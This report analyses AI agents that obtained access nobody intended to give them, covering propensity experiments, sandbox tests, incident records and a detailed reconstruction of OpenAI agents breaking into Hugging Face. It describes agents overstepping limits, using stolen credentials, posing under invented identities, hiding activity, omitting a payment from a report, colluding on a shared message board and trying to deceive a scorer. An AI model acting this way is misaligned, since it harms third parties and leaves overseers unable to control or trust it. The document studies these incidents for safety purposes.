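The paper states that the Claude models complied perfectly with the ban, but its figures show this only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in every run, though never more than the task needed. A model can therefore use no more of a resource than it needs and still violate a ban on using it. A measure of excess copies would not detect this.

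Zhang and colleagues also see a "concerning tendency" to disregard limits when an agent's survival is at stake, but the evidence for this is thin. Under the threat, o4-mini made copies in one more run than before and made too many in two runs instead of none. Differences that small could easily be chance, and the other three models made copies just as often as they had without the threat. By comparison, the ban had a large effect on two of the four models.

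The scaffold may have inflated the number of violations. At each step, the agent could run a command or declare the job finished. It couldn't ask a person whether the ban covered extra copies, or report that it couldn't do the job within the rules. An agent that respected the ban could only keep checking the load until time ran out, and the paper lists such passive watching as one way agents failed. A firm would probably prefer an agent that stopped and asked, but this design can't show how many models would have done so.

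Critics often object that the scenarios in these experiments are contrived. Zhang and colleagues reply that crash tests are simplified too, and that a simple scenario lets researchers identify what caused the behaviour. They add that many individual developers and small teams give agents direct control of a cluster without the access controls that large companies use. That is a good defence of the opportunity they gave the agents, but it doesn't address the wording of the instructions, which pushed the agents towards copying in one scenario and ruled out the alternatives in the other.

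### Retraining the model instead of fixing the program

The objection about wording carries less weight against *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which the security laboratory Irregular published in September 2026. Irregular used one instance of an open-weight model to run a coding agent and another to run an application that translated plain requests into a query language. Irregular had invented the language, so the model could not have learned it beforehand, and the application initially scored 0%. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly.

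The agent traced the problem to the model, trained the model further and deployed the new version, although the instruction had not mentioned training or deployment. Because both instances loaded the same weights, this also replaced the model that future instances of the agent would run on.

The agent already had the application's code, the weights, training tools and a way to deploy a new model, and nobody had told it not to use them. Retraining is also a sensible way to teach a model an unfamiliar language. The agent therefore took no access it had not been given, but it used its permissions to produce an effect that nobody had considered when granting them, much as the firm's agent could reach the customer database by editing a program that has the password. Irregular similarly argues that training and deployment can each be legitimate while their combination produces lasting changes that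 nobody separately authorised.

Agents were more likely to propose retraining when the weights and training tools were available, and less likely when there was a clear fix within the application itself. This fits the modest version of the argument about goals, in which an agent seeks whatever it lacks for its task. Capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task or project files hinted at it. They were less reliable at carrying out the whole update, so for now some of the protection comes from their lack of skill.

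Two further results show why the change matters for access. In the first, the retrained model could reproduce sensitive information it had absorbed, without the original source. Suppose the firm's agent can read customer records and uses some of them as training data. Every other program running on the same model might then give out those records, including programs with no permission to open the database. In the second, retraining removed a refusal the model had learned, and every service and agent that shared the model lost it too.

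Irregular's earlier *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes a simulated company network built to reproduce cases in which agents on routine tasks had overstepped. In one of those cases, a model had collected login tokens from its surroundings, including one it knew belonged to another user. This case is much closer to the example of the colleague's password in the project folder than the case of the extra copy of a web service is.

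### A deliberately weakened sandbox

Anthropic put several of its own models in a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened, and counted the scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports rates of 39% for Claude Mythos 5, 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2. Because the sandbox was weak by design, these rates don't show how often a model could escape a secure one.

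The two lower rates are practically the same, so only the fall from 39% to about 3% needs explaining. Lack of skill can't explain it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that this model matched or beat Mythos 5 across the company's cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on all of them. Opus 5.5 should therefore have been at least as able as Mythos 5 to find and use what lay outside the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 is even better at finding security flaws, as Kovacs (2026) notes in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. Propensity fell as capability rose across these models, which counts against the idea that stronger models will inevitably take more access than they were given.

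The rates alone don't show why the later models did better. Anthropic may have trained them against this behaviour. It had good reason to, since Claude models had got into real companies' systems during tests, in incidents it disclosed from July 2026. If the training scenarios resembled the sandbox test, the improvement might not extend to other kinds of opening. The later models may also have been quicker to recognise that they were being tested.

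The artificial setting does not explain the high rate for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested the model on a cybersecurity exercise with real internet access, it took actions beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs (21%). The two percentages measure different things and shouldn't be compared directly, but a firm that had seen only the sandbox result would have had good reason for concern.

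Anthropic has been cautious about the lower rates. With Mythos 5.1, it raised its assessment of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low", because the incidents had made it less certain. It kept the assessment at "low" for Opus 5.5, even though that model did much better in the sandbox. Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the risk is still low with Mythos 5.2.

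A 3% rate adds up over many tasks. If an agent had a 3.1% chance of using outside access each time it met such an opening, it would have a 27% chance of doing so at least once over ten openings and a 96% chance over 100. This assumes that the chance is the same for every opening. A few kinds of scenario probably account for most of the cases, so the firm's risk depends on how often its work resembles them, and most invoices, for example, don't come with an unguarded password.

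### When a model suspects a test

These counts are harder to interpret if the model thinks it is being watched. A careful agent might well suspect a test whenever it finds an unguarded password.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 90% of Anthropic's sandbox scenarios and never used outside access in those. The overall rate of 3.1% would then come entirely from the other 10%, where the rate would be 31%. If suspicion made no difference, the rate would be 3.1% in both groups. The first assumption is extreme, and nothing suggests it is true, but the test result alone can't rule it out.

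Anthropic can look for such suspicion without relying on what a model writes. An investigator reviews records of the model's behaviour using interpretability tools, which read the model's internal states, and a judge then scores whether awareness of being tested shaped a real choice. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found such an influence in 32% of records for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

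Test awareness rose slowly, which makes it a less convincing explanation for the sudden fall in the sandbox rate. Between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, the awareness figure rose by seven points and the sandbox rate hardly changed. The comparison leaves out Mythos 5, where it would help most, and the records come from a different set of tests.

Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how test awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction. This seems fair. Anthropic's guidelines ask Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If training had fully achieved that, it wouldn't matter how often the model suspected a test. But measuring how often it does can't show whether training succeeded. Researchers would need to compare the model's choices in matched scenarios that differ in how much they look like tests. Even the frequency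 is uncertain, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Suspecting a test can make a model behave better or worse. People usually assume that it behaves better, which would make the true rate of misbehaviour higher than the measured one, but a model that thinks nothing around it is real also has less reason to hold back. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration error had in fact connected it to the open internet, and it broke into real organisations' systems.

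## Recorded cases in training, testing and everyday use

In the experiments on propensity, researchers usually planted the key or created the security gap themselves. Since 2024, developers and outsiders have also recorded cases in which agents took access that nobody had meant to leave available. Most of these cases come from the developers' own training and testing, and several from security tests in which someone had told the agent to break into something.

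### Two cases from before 2026

OpenAI described an early case in the system card for o1-preview, a reasoning model released in September 2024. OpenAI had asked the model to break into a program on another machine in a test network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, an exercise known as capture the flag. Because of a bug, the target failed to start. The model looked around the network and found that the service managing the test machines was misconfigured and would accept its commands. The model used the service to start a new copy of the target and read the text.

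The facts come from OpenAI's own test records and are not in dispute. The model found access that someone had left open. It had permission to attack the target, but nobody had decided to let it use the management service. OpenAI called the behaviour benign and compared it to ordinary troubleshooting. OpenAI also saw elements of instrumental convergence, because the model gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible.

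The case of ROME is more alarming and less certain. ROME is an open-source agent that a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba trained partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. According to the team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), a firewall at Alibaba's cloud service gave the first warning when it flagged traffic from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to probe the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing calculations.

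The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several runs and coincided with times when the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent itself had started the steps that led to the traffic. It had opened a connection to an outside computer, which could have let someone in past the firewall, and had diverted graphics processors from training to mining. Neither action was part of any assigned task or needed to complete one.

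If the team is right, ROME took a general resource that was useless for its work, which is closer to Bostrom's prediction than to the more modest one that agents seek whatever their task lacks. The team calls the behaviour a side effect of reinforcement learning with free use of tools. This doesn't explain much, because training rewarded ROME for completing tasks and there is no obvious way mining would have raised its score. The team's account of the episode omits the number of mining attempts and who would have received the money, so other causes are possible. For example, the team built training tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and ROME might have run something harmful that it found in one of them.

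Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported that neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately responded to requests for comment. The researchers tightened ROME's restrictions and added training examples in which an agent avoids unsafe actions.

### Security tests that reached real companies

The four incidents in which Anthropic wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access took place between January and July 2026. They comprised seven test runs, all of them capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular. The instructions set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden text, and Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The runs involved four models:

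- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task.
- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
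- An internal research model searched about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

Mythos 5 combined several routes. It needed an account to publish the package and a phone number to get the account, so it tried to find money for the number, including by using other people's payment credentials. It failed to pay for anything, but found a free way to register. The package, which it built itself, gave it the credentials.

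The first two affected organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the activity. Anthropic found out only because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, which led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. That review found six of the seven runs. Anthropic found the seventh, the January run, in August while collecting records for METR. A search of about 481 million records then found nothing else as severe.

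The facts are therefore fairly secure, but Anthropic changed its interpretation of them. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, on the grounds that Claude had believed it was in a simulation and so had treated real systems as part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too much on Claude's stated beliefs, and it judged the behaviour to be misaligned.

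Anthropic had tested the earlier explanation by restarting Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changing the evidence in front of it. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the preceding history, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

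In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was a permitted target. It became much less likely to proceed when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model may have stopped only by chance, because it continued the attack in most of the runs that Anthropic restarted.

The July explanation is still partly persuasive. Anthropic had told the models to attack something and had given them false information about their surroundings. Anthropic found no sign in these cases that the models pursued goals of their own, coordinated with other agents or hid what they had done. But a mistaken belief in a simulation can't explain why Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew was real.

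Anthropic later built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models always stated first that the environment was simulated. They were right, so it is hard to know how they would have behaved in a real environment.

Irregular's tests led to a similar incident with an OpenAI model. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that this model, too, had been told it had no internet access and had attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. It found credentials for the site and used them to operate it. Irregular reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same testing environment.

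Meta and Google have confirmed cases too. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Together, these cases show that the behaviour occurs in more than one developer's models. They are weaker evidence of how common such openings are, because several of them resulted from the same faulty testing environment.

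### OpenAI agents on ordinary tasks

In May and June 2026, OpenAI agents also went beyond their grants during work unrelated to security. Some had timed tasks that required several rounds of online research. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes their web access as nominally read-only. However, the agents used several wikis, which anyone can edit, as message boards.

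The programmer Simon Willison dates the agents' first test edits to 11 May. On 24 May, they began posting on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Independent researchers led by the Nightingale Collective later found about 17,000 posts there, under more than 3,700 names. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the agents passed on answers and links, tried to predict later questions and shared ways around their sandbox limits.

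A moderator of the wiki noticed the posts in June and began deleting them, and the agents put up backup pages. Visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day. The researchers reconstructed this from the wiki's edit history, and OpenAI acknowledged in September that the agents were its own. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had since identified 12 more websites, though they were inferring that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

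The agents found a way to communicate that was already open to them. The wiki let anyone post, and OpenAI let the agents browse the web, but neither OpenAI nor the wiki's operators had decided to let thousands of sessions share their answers. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to keep shared mechanisms to a minimum is hard to follow when agents share the public web.

Over the same weeks, agents on data-gathering tasks tried to get past access controls. Hensley (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets*, summarises a *New York Times* report of four such attempts, which targeted a university library in New Mexico, a public repository of American employment and education data, and two Australian health data services. In the one attempt that clearly succeeded, an agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics service and reached aggregate spending figures and some files that were not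 public. The authorities said they had no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

OpenAI confirmed the four attempts, according to the *Times*, but Australia was still investigating, so details may change. Australia also criticised OpenAI for taking about three months to notify it. These attempts are especially relevant to the firm with the invoicing program because the agents met an obstacle during routine research and looked for another way to get the data, though nobody had asked them to attack anything.

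On 26 June, an OpenAI research model spent someone else's test currency. OpenAI had asked it to update a cryptocurrency trading app and deploy the app's contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) to a test network called Sepolia. Deploying them required a fee in the network's tokens. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that the model first tried and failed to get free tokens. It then searched for accounts whose access phrases were public, found one with enough tokens and used it to pay the fee.

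The model had no permission to spend the tokens, although they had no market value and the owner of an account with a public access phrase could hardly have expected it to stay private. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* adds that the model did not mention the payment when it reported on its work. That omission is more worrying than the loss, because the person who set the task had no way of knowing that anything needed approval. According to AiSeek's *OpenAI Internal Model Uses Someone Else’s Funds on Sepolia Without Permission* (2026), the model checked 362 accounts, and OpenAI found out only on 25 September, when it extended its monitoring to records of past activity.

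### Invented identities

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on simulated company networks in 122 runs. Unlike Irregular, it gave the agents internet access on purpose, so they could download tools. AISI told the agents which networks they could attack and listed several systems they could not, but it did not explain what they could do on the rest of the internet. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters.

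AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used those identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

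Here the agent tried to gain access by asking the maintainer for it. If the maintainer had agreed, that consent would have been based on a lie, as the TaskRabbit worker's was in 2023. This time nobody was helping the model, and the maintainer refused.

Agents also obtained access from each other. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to use accounts it had set up, and later agents used the accounts. GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another developer's agent had left in public. It also opened accounts with outside services and made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet, although this did not achieve its purpose.

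AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. It found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. The actions are well documented, and GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some had broken its rules. But AISI could not tell when, or how far, Mythos 5 realised that it was dealing with real people.

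The test was partly at fault, because mistakes in the instructions led the agent in some runs to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off the developers' models. That seems unlikely in this case, since a government body found the behaviour and outsiders saw part of it.

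Anthropic found no concealment or coordination in its own four incidents, but in AISI's test, Mythos 5 disguised its earlier activity and agents shared accounts.

### Everyday use

Coding agents have used credentials they found during ordinary work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes several cases from the company's own use of the model. In one, the agent lacked a login for a code-hosting service, so it found and used a misplaced token that it knew belonged to another user. In another, it found a token for the chat service Slack and used it to ask an information bot a question from its user's account. The second case is less clear-cut because the token belonged to the person the agent was working for.

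Later models did similar things. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview searched for user credentials in ways the company considered reckless. In a case OpenAI reported, a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a data-processing job running. When the job could not read its files, the agent found stored login tokens and copied them to another machine. The user had not authorised it to use those tokens. Developers chose all these examples from their own records, so there is little reason to doubt that they happened, but the examples don't show how many similar tasks went well.

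One of the best-known business losses also involved a found token. In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, reported that an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted the company's live database. The agent was working on a test version of the system when it ran into a problem with credentials. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live data and its backups. The token was meant for managing web addresses, but the hosting company, Railway, accepted it for far more. Railway later recovered the data.

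Most of this account comes from Crane, who had an interest in blaming the agent and the hosting company, but the deletion itself is not in doubt. It shows that a person's purpose in creating a credential may do little to limit what an agent can do with it. If the firm with the invoicing program leaves such a token in its project folder, what the agent can do with it depends on what the service accepts, whatever the employee intended.

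Other reports of losses are weaker evidence that agents gain new access, because an agent can delete files it already has access to. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes complaints from three developers, one of whom said that the agent began deleting things after it had finished its task.

*Agents of Chaos*, a study of OpenClaw agents by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, found that agents with broad permissions may show little initiative. In February 2026, the team gave six agents their own virtual machines, with email, a chat service and unrestricted shell access. The agents could also rewrite their own instructions. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks talking to them and trying to make them fail.

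The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed sensitive information and used resources without limit. In most of these cases, people gained access through the agent, as in Hardy's confused deputy, rather than the agent gaining access through people. One agent reduced its own abilities. A researcher who was not its owner asked it to delete an email containing a secret. It had no tool for deleting single emails, so it eventually reset its whole email client, with the researcher's approval, and lost access to its mail.

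The agents could schedule tasks for themselves, which would have let them pursue projects without waiting for a person, but they rarely did so unless their owners told them to. They tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to act independently, and they needed a lot of human help to open email accounts. Axios mentions another OpenClaw agent that set out to find a job without prompting, but Shapira and colleagues suggest that such initiative was unusual in early 2026. Their agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, so the result may not hold for later models.

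### The cases by route

The table groups the main cases by the route that mattered most, although several agents used more than one.

| Main route | Agent | What it was doing | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI test | Security test | A server reachable from the internet, which did not work as intended |
| Find left open | o1-preview | Security test | Use of the service that managed the test machines |
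| Find left open | ROME | Training on other tasks | Processors for mining, and an outside connection |
| Find left open | OpenAI agents on wikis | Looking things up online | A way to share answers |
| Find left open | OpenAI research model | Updating a trading app | Tokens to pay a fee |
| Find left open | Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's own use | Ordinary coding | Another user's access to a code-hosting service |
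| Find left open | Claude Opus 4.6, PocketOS | Ordinary coding | The power to delete a live database |
| Buy or ask | Mythos 5, AISI test | Security test | Nothing, because the maintainer refused |
| Break a control | Opus 4.7 | Security test | A company's credentials and live data |
| Break a control | Mythos 5, Anthropic test | Security test | A security company's credentials and database |
| Break a control | OpenAI agent, Australia | Gathering data | Health statistics that were not public |

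Agents most often found access that someone had left open. Such cases also trigger the fewest alarms, so their true share may be higher. Hardly any cases involved buying. Mythos 5 tried to pay for a phone number and failed, and the trading app's fee came from somebody else's account.

Apart from ROME, the agents mostly took things that helped with their immediate task. None of these accounts describes an agent copying its own weights to another machine or saving up money. That fits the modest version of the argument about goals, although an agent quietly stockpiling resources would also be harder to notice.

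### What the reports can't show

Shapira and colleagues set out only to show that something can happen, and one case is enough for that. It is harder to estimate how often it happens, because developers seldom publish how many runs gave agents a similar chance.

Reported rates of these incidents can mislead. AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, in a hard exercise with open internet access and some faulty instructions. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but the runs varied greatly, and many may have given the agent little reason to look beyond its exercise. Neither rate is a good estimate for a coding agent in an office. In the wiki case, the 3,700 names may not represent 3,700 different agents, and the count leaves out every agent that never posted.

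Developers also choose what to disclose. OpenAI knew about the wiki posts for weeks before outsiders published them. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints a statement in which the company said it had considered the case similar to misalignment it had already reported, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. This may be true, but without disclosure from OpenAI, the people running the affected wikis had to work out for themselves what was happening. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether the case proved the need for mandatory reporting.

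OpenAI then began to disclose much more. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported a new internal process for raising such cases, and *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala) noted that the six included misused credentials and files moved online. Nine days later, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that more than 50 images from ChatGPT users had appeared on the internet. In October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) described four more cases, including two that OpenAI rated critical but did not discover or disclose until months later.

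The rush of reports in the second half of 2026 came partly from companies searching old records that nobody had checked before. More capable agents with more access probably contributed too, but the reports don't show how much each cause mattered. The rush therefore does not prove that agents were misbehaving more often. A developer that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds may also look worse than one that does neither.

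Outsiders usually lack the evidence to judge why an agent acted as it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that existing reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive records such as an agent's written reasoning and browsing history. Even those records may not be enough to explain the agent's behaviour. Anthropic had Claude's full reasoning in July but changed its judgement by September, after running experiments that required access to the models.

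## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of agents gaining access that nobody meant them to have. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, published a technical report. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It draws on transcripts of about 1,300 agents, including their written reasoning, and on a copy of the messages the agents had sent each other.

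OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data called a flag. Each agent had a shell in its own sandbox and no direct connection to the internet. The agents could install software through OpenAI's in-house package service, which fetched packages from public repositories. That service was the weak point because all the agents shared it and it could reach the internet.

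About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

### From a missing file to control of the package service

The trouble began two months earlier, during training on tasks unrelated to security. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files it couldn't download. It tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed, but left a file on the service. On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database it couldn't get. It left a note in the package service asking any agent that found the database to upload it.

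Other agents came across such notes the next day and started leaving their own. They didn't have to break anything to do this, because OpenAI had given them all the same login for installing packages. (In the same weeks, other OpenAI agents were sharing answers on public wikis.)

Agents also used other people's credentials from the start. On 13 May, an agent with controlled web access searched Hugging Face for the same protein file using a user's login token that was already public. On 26 May, agents found six more exposed tokens and used them to set up a small application on Hugging Face that relayed web traffic. OpenAI found no link between these events and the July break-in. Also on 26 May, agents got the package service to connect them to the internet, partly using information from the notes.

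On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run obtained administrator rights over the package service, and one created a lasting account for itself. Within days they could run their own commands on the service. Their activity overwhelmed the service, which went down late on 4 July. Staff investigated, found the unauthorised account, took the service offline and rebuilt it, which also erased the messages. They removed the shared login from new work and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The tests resumed on 7 July.

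According to OpenAI, the agents that set up a new message board on 8 July, after the rebuild, ran on a model that had been in training while the earlier board and the unintended internet access existed. Erasing the messages did not change what the model might have learned from that period.

### Five days in July

Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached a public website through the rebuilt package service. By that evening, an agent had concluded that its task was impossible. It found a new way to leave messages in the service and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

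Wijk and colleagues note that the agents could post with the minimum permissions needed to install packages, so strict least privilege would not have closed this channel. In the take-grant model, the board joined separate sandboxes into one group, in which any agent could obtain what any other had found.

On 9 July, agents gained access to three kinds of resources outside their sandboxes. Two agents took full control of the virtual machines that their sandboxes ran on, and one of those agents then got past OpenAI's network controls. Agents also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, which gave them a more flexible connection to the internet. They also found a leaked login for someone's account at a storage service that OpenAI does not name, and used the account to store tools, data and more credentials until 13 July.

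On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Other agents opened their own accounts and asked for access to private datasets, and a few owners agreed.

Early on 11 July, an agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal some of the company's credentials. That afternoon, another agent ran its first command on one of the servers. Less than 13 hours after gaining control of one server process, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers and took credentials for Hugging Face's databases, internal chat, private network and source code. They downloaded four private code repositories and a 731-megabyte private dataset.

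Hugging Face reported in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* that it later recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. The attack moved quickly partly because hundreds of agents could try different approaches at once, and each could start from what the others had posted.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended these agents' runs, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some assumed the service was overloaded and waited for it to come back.

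The agents had also returned to OpenAI's own systems. On 13 July, they regained administrator rights over the package service. On 19 July, they took over the machine it ran on and then a whole cluster in OpenAI's research environment. They read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

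In a separate run that day, agents on a different research model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves administrators again. Ending a run therefore does not necessarily remove the access its agents gained, and later agents can use whatever access remains.

### Who noticed, and when

People at OpenAI saw parts of this as it happened. The table shows when the agents made each of their main gains and when somebody noticed.

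| What the agents gained | When | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| A way to leave each other messages | 12 May | An internal OpenAI team, in late May |
| Internet access through the package service | 26 May | The same team, at about the same time |
| Administrator rights over the package service | 26 June | OpenAI had an alert about related activity on 27 June and found the rights on 5 July |
| Internet access after the rebuild | 8 July | OpenAI, after an alert on 19 July |
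| Control of Hugging Face servers | 11 July | Hugging Face, which locked the agents out on 13 July |
| Control of an OpenAI cluster | 19 July | OpenAI, the same day |

On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. The people who handled the outage a week later did not realise how important the messages were. Better alarms alone would not have been enough, because the staff on duty had the essential facts and misjudged them.

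On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Neither company yet knew whose agents they were when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) stresses that OpenAI was unaware of the breach for about a week.

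Even after the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, people were much slower than the agents. Staff didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37, and in the meantime the agents read the stored secrets and took control of the cluster.

OpenAI monitors the written reasoning of many of its agents, but it was not doing so in these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitors using lessons from this incident, so their success on the same records is weaker evidence that they would catch a different kind of incident.

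### What the agents were after

OpenAI (2026) first reported that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to their tasks. The outside investigation, however, found that within an hour of the first message on the main board, an agent had proposed a way to work out the flag for any task without attacking the program. Another agent soon confirmed that it worked.

After reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, the agents concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag the wrong way. They spent the next few days looking for a way to deceive the scorer, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how it worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how flags were obtained, so these agents could have submitted theirs on the first night, and the attack did nothing to raise their scores.

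Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. Many agents had more than one reason: 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. The model classified about 60 agents as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they found the two motives hard to tell apart. The broad result is still convincing because it fits the messages on the board, most of which by then concerned ways to trick the scorer.

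In the same analysis, 66 of the 100 agents showed a broader interest in getting credentials or infrastructure that the group could share. In most of the other recorded cases, agents took the specific thing their task lacked, as the modest version of the argument about goals predicts. Here, many of them gathered access because it might prove useful, which is closer to what Omohundro predicted. But they still wanted it for the sake of a test score, and OpenAI's report describes no attempt to copy a model's weights.

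Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% joined the board. But of the 533 agents active on it during the attack, more than 90% took part. An experiment that tests one agent at a time, as most propensity experiments do, would miss this group effect.

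Some agents also took risks for the group. To learn about the scorer, an agent had to rig its own submission, which might ruin its result and could only help the others. One agent agreed to do this after others urged it to, even though much of its budget was unused. It reasoned that its own chances were probably already close to zero because it had seen the flag. The agent that first suggested these experiments backed out of its own when it estimated the risk to its task at more than 10%. The agents therefore often expected to lose little by taking these risks, though many also shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks.

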